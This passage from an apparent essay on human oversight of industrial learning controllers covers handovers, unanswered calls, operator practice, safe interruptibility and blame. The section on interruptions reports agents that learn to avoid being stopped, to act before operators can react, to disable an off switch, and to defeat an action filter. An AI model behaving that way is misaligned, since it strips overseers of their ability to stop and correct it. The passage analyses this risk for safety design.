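Alhazmi proposes blocking any intervention while the forecast stays within limits, and handing control to a fixed procedure or an operator if the plant stops following the forecast. In a small pilot on four scenarios, using only DeepSeek-V4-Flash, such caution reduced the share of time the model ran the plant without handing over to an operator. That share was 100% at first, when the forecasts took the current disturbance into account. It fell to 84.5% when they did not, as they could not in a real plant. A conservative block on interventions cut it to 40.8%, even with forecasts that included the disturbance.

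The operator would be in charge for all but 40.8% of the 48 hours, or about 28 hours, so one person could not cover two such plants during disturbances like these. The pilot involved no human operators, so it measures how much work the model would pass to people but not whether they would do it better.

### Handover, silence and practice

A careless handover can cause an unwanted movement. Suppose the learned controller has opened the steam valve to 62%, but the operator's dial is still at 40% from last month. If manual control starts from the dial setting, the valve jumps to 40% when the operator takes over. To prevent this, the panel should copy the valve's actual position before manual control starts. The bolting robot deals with the same problem by going to a safe state before control is transferred, and the operator lines up a handheld stylus with the tool before engaging it.

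Even an experienced operator needed 3 to 10 seconds to take over the bolting robot. The packing arm could finish a whole pick in that time, so it has to stop before anyone takes over.

The person who answers a call also needs a way to act. Pagliara and colleagues describe an earlier bolting system that recognised five kinds of failure without error in its own tests. It retried after one kind and called for help after the other four, but its developers had not specified an interface for the person who came.

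A person who is called may not answer. Annex III requires remote-controlled mobile machines to stop automatically if no validation signal arrives within a set time, and on-call systems can apply the same principle. If nobody acknowledges the packing arm's call within a minute, the system can alert a second person while the arm stays still, however long the wait. A chemical plant that can't safely stop at once could drop to its lowest stable production rate, which was one of the procedures available to Alhazmi's models. Some designers make the supervisor press a button at intervals to show they are there, but a person can press it without looking at the machine.

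If a person hands control back to the AI too early, the problem can recur. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) studied software agents and found that knowing an agent's recent errors improved predictions of its next ones. In simulations, a policy that took recent errors into account did better overall than leaving either the person or the AI in charge throughout. The policy was also very sensitive to the fixed cost of human control. When that cost rose from 25% below the baseline to 25% above it, the person's share of the time fell from 76% to 14% in runs that began under AI control. The model assumes that the supervisor sees errors promptly, and it doesn't cover emergency stops. For the packing arm, the study suggests waiting for more than one good pick before returning to automatic operation, and not basing the number of picks on wages.

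Practice is hard to arrange. The supervisor of ten machines would handle about 40 calls in an eight-hour shift and become very good at common problems without ever meeting the rare ones. The trained operator of the bolting robot tightened the bolt under manual control in 19 of 20 trials. In the other trial, the arm hit itself. The operator hadn't noticed it getting close, although the screen showed the arm's full posture. At the Joint European Torus, a fusion experiment in England, the median time to run one bolt by remote control ranged from 163 to 240 seconds, depending on the operator's experience.

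The short spells of manual control that Bainbridge suggests would help supervisors keep up their ordinary skills. To practise for rare faults, they need a simulator or staged faults in a test mode. A factory could measure how quickly supervisors take over in these exercises and schedule more of them when takeovers get slower.

### What interruptions teach a learning controller

Stopping a machine that is still learning can change what it learns. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, give the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 points for sorting a box indoors and 1 point for carrying one in from outside. It rains half the time, and when it rains a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside, so it earns nothing. Leaving aside the time it takes to go out, the average reward outdoors falls to

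0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5,

which is less than 0.6. The robot learns to stay indoors, although its owner wanted the opposite. The packing arm could similarly learn to leave bags on one side of the bin if operators often stop it there. A worse outcome would be an arm that learned to grasp faster, before the operator could react.

Whether a program learns to adapt to interruptions depends on its learning method. Q-learning, a common method, scores each action by the best action that could follow it, so an interruption doesn't lower the score of what came before. Sarsa, a close relative, uses the action that actually followed and does adapt to interruptions, though Orseau and Armstrong show how to modify it so that it doesn't. Langlois and Everitt (2021) extend the analysis to other kinds of override in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*. They find that methods which only search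 for the highest total reward can learn to avoid the supervisor, for example by disabling an off switch in advance. They also mention an earlier experiment in which a learning program found inputs that defeated the filter on its actions. However, a controller whose learning ignores overrides will also fail to learn from damage to its own motors.

Orseau and Armstrong's proof requires the controller to keep exploring, so early in training, pressing the button must sometimes have no effect, which is unacceptable for a safety stop on machinery. The proofs also assume a limited number of distinct situations, and camera images vary too much to meet that assumption. It is safer to let the stop work every time and train later with the motors off, as in the test mode described earlier. Engineers should still check the recordings, because deleting the interrupted attempts can bias the controller too.

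Developers often use takeovers as corrective training data, as Luo and colleagues note, so people's reasons for intervening also matter. *Q-OIL* (2026), a study of people correcting robot arms, found that they tend to step in when the robot stops making progress, and that their corrections are often not the best ones. A controller trained on such data may learn more about when people get impatient than about which situations are dangerous. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) adds that frequent guidance can slow learning, and that letting the robot explore within safety boundaries often works better.

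*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) shows that machines may adapt to their neighbours' interruptions even when each ignores its own. For example, if operators keep stopping one packing arm, the arm next to it could learn to rely on those pauses and reach into the shared space.

### Does oversight shift the blame?

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that the person nearest to an automated system often takes the blame for failures they could barely influence. This protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Ben Green reviewed 41 policies for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and found that people mostly can't do the oversight these policies expect,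 and that requiring it makes flawed systems look acceptable.

The Uber crash in Tempe partly fits this pattern. Prosecutors charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, but found no basis for charging Uber. Yet the company had chosen to put only one operator in each car and to limit the car's automatic braking.

Errors still happen when no person is supervising, and operators catch some of them, as the crew of the earlier Lion Air flight did. That is a good argument for oversight where people have time to act, but the supervisor of a fast robot arm doesn't have that time.

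Although the law places the main duty on the manufacturer, the Machinery Regulation governs products and doesn't stop an employer from disciplining a supervisor after an accident, or a prosecutor from bringing charges. Sharma and Pursiainen warn that delegating decisions to autonomous systems blurs responsibility among designers, operators and owners, and a person with a stop button is the easiest of these to identify.

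Green would require the institution to show evidence that the proposed oversight works before it uses the system. For the packing arm, that would mean running the staged-error test described earlier at the supervisors' real workload. Approval needs this test as much as veto does, because an operator who approves 360 picks an hour leaves a signed record of consent to each one, including any that injures someone.

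The same evidence would make it fairer to judge a supervisor afterwards. A factory could hold the supervisor responsible for a missed error only if the record showed that the warning appeared, that there was enough time to act and that no other machine was calling the supervisor at the time.
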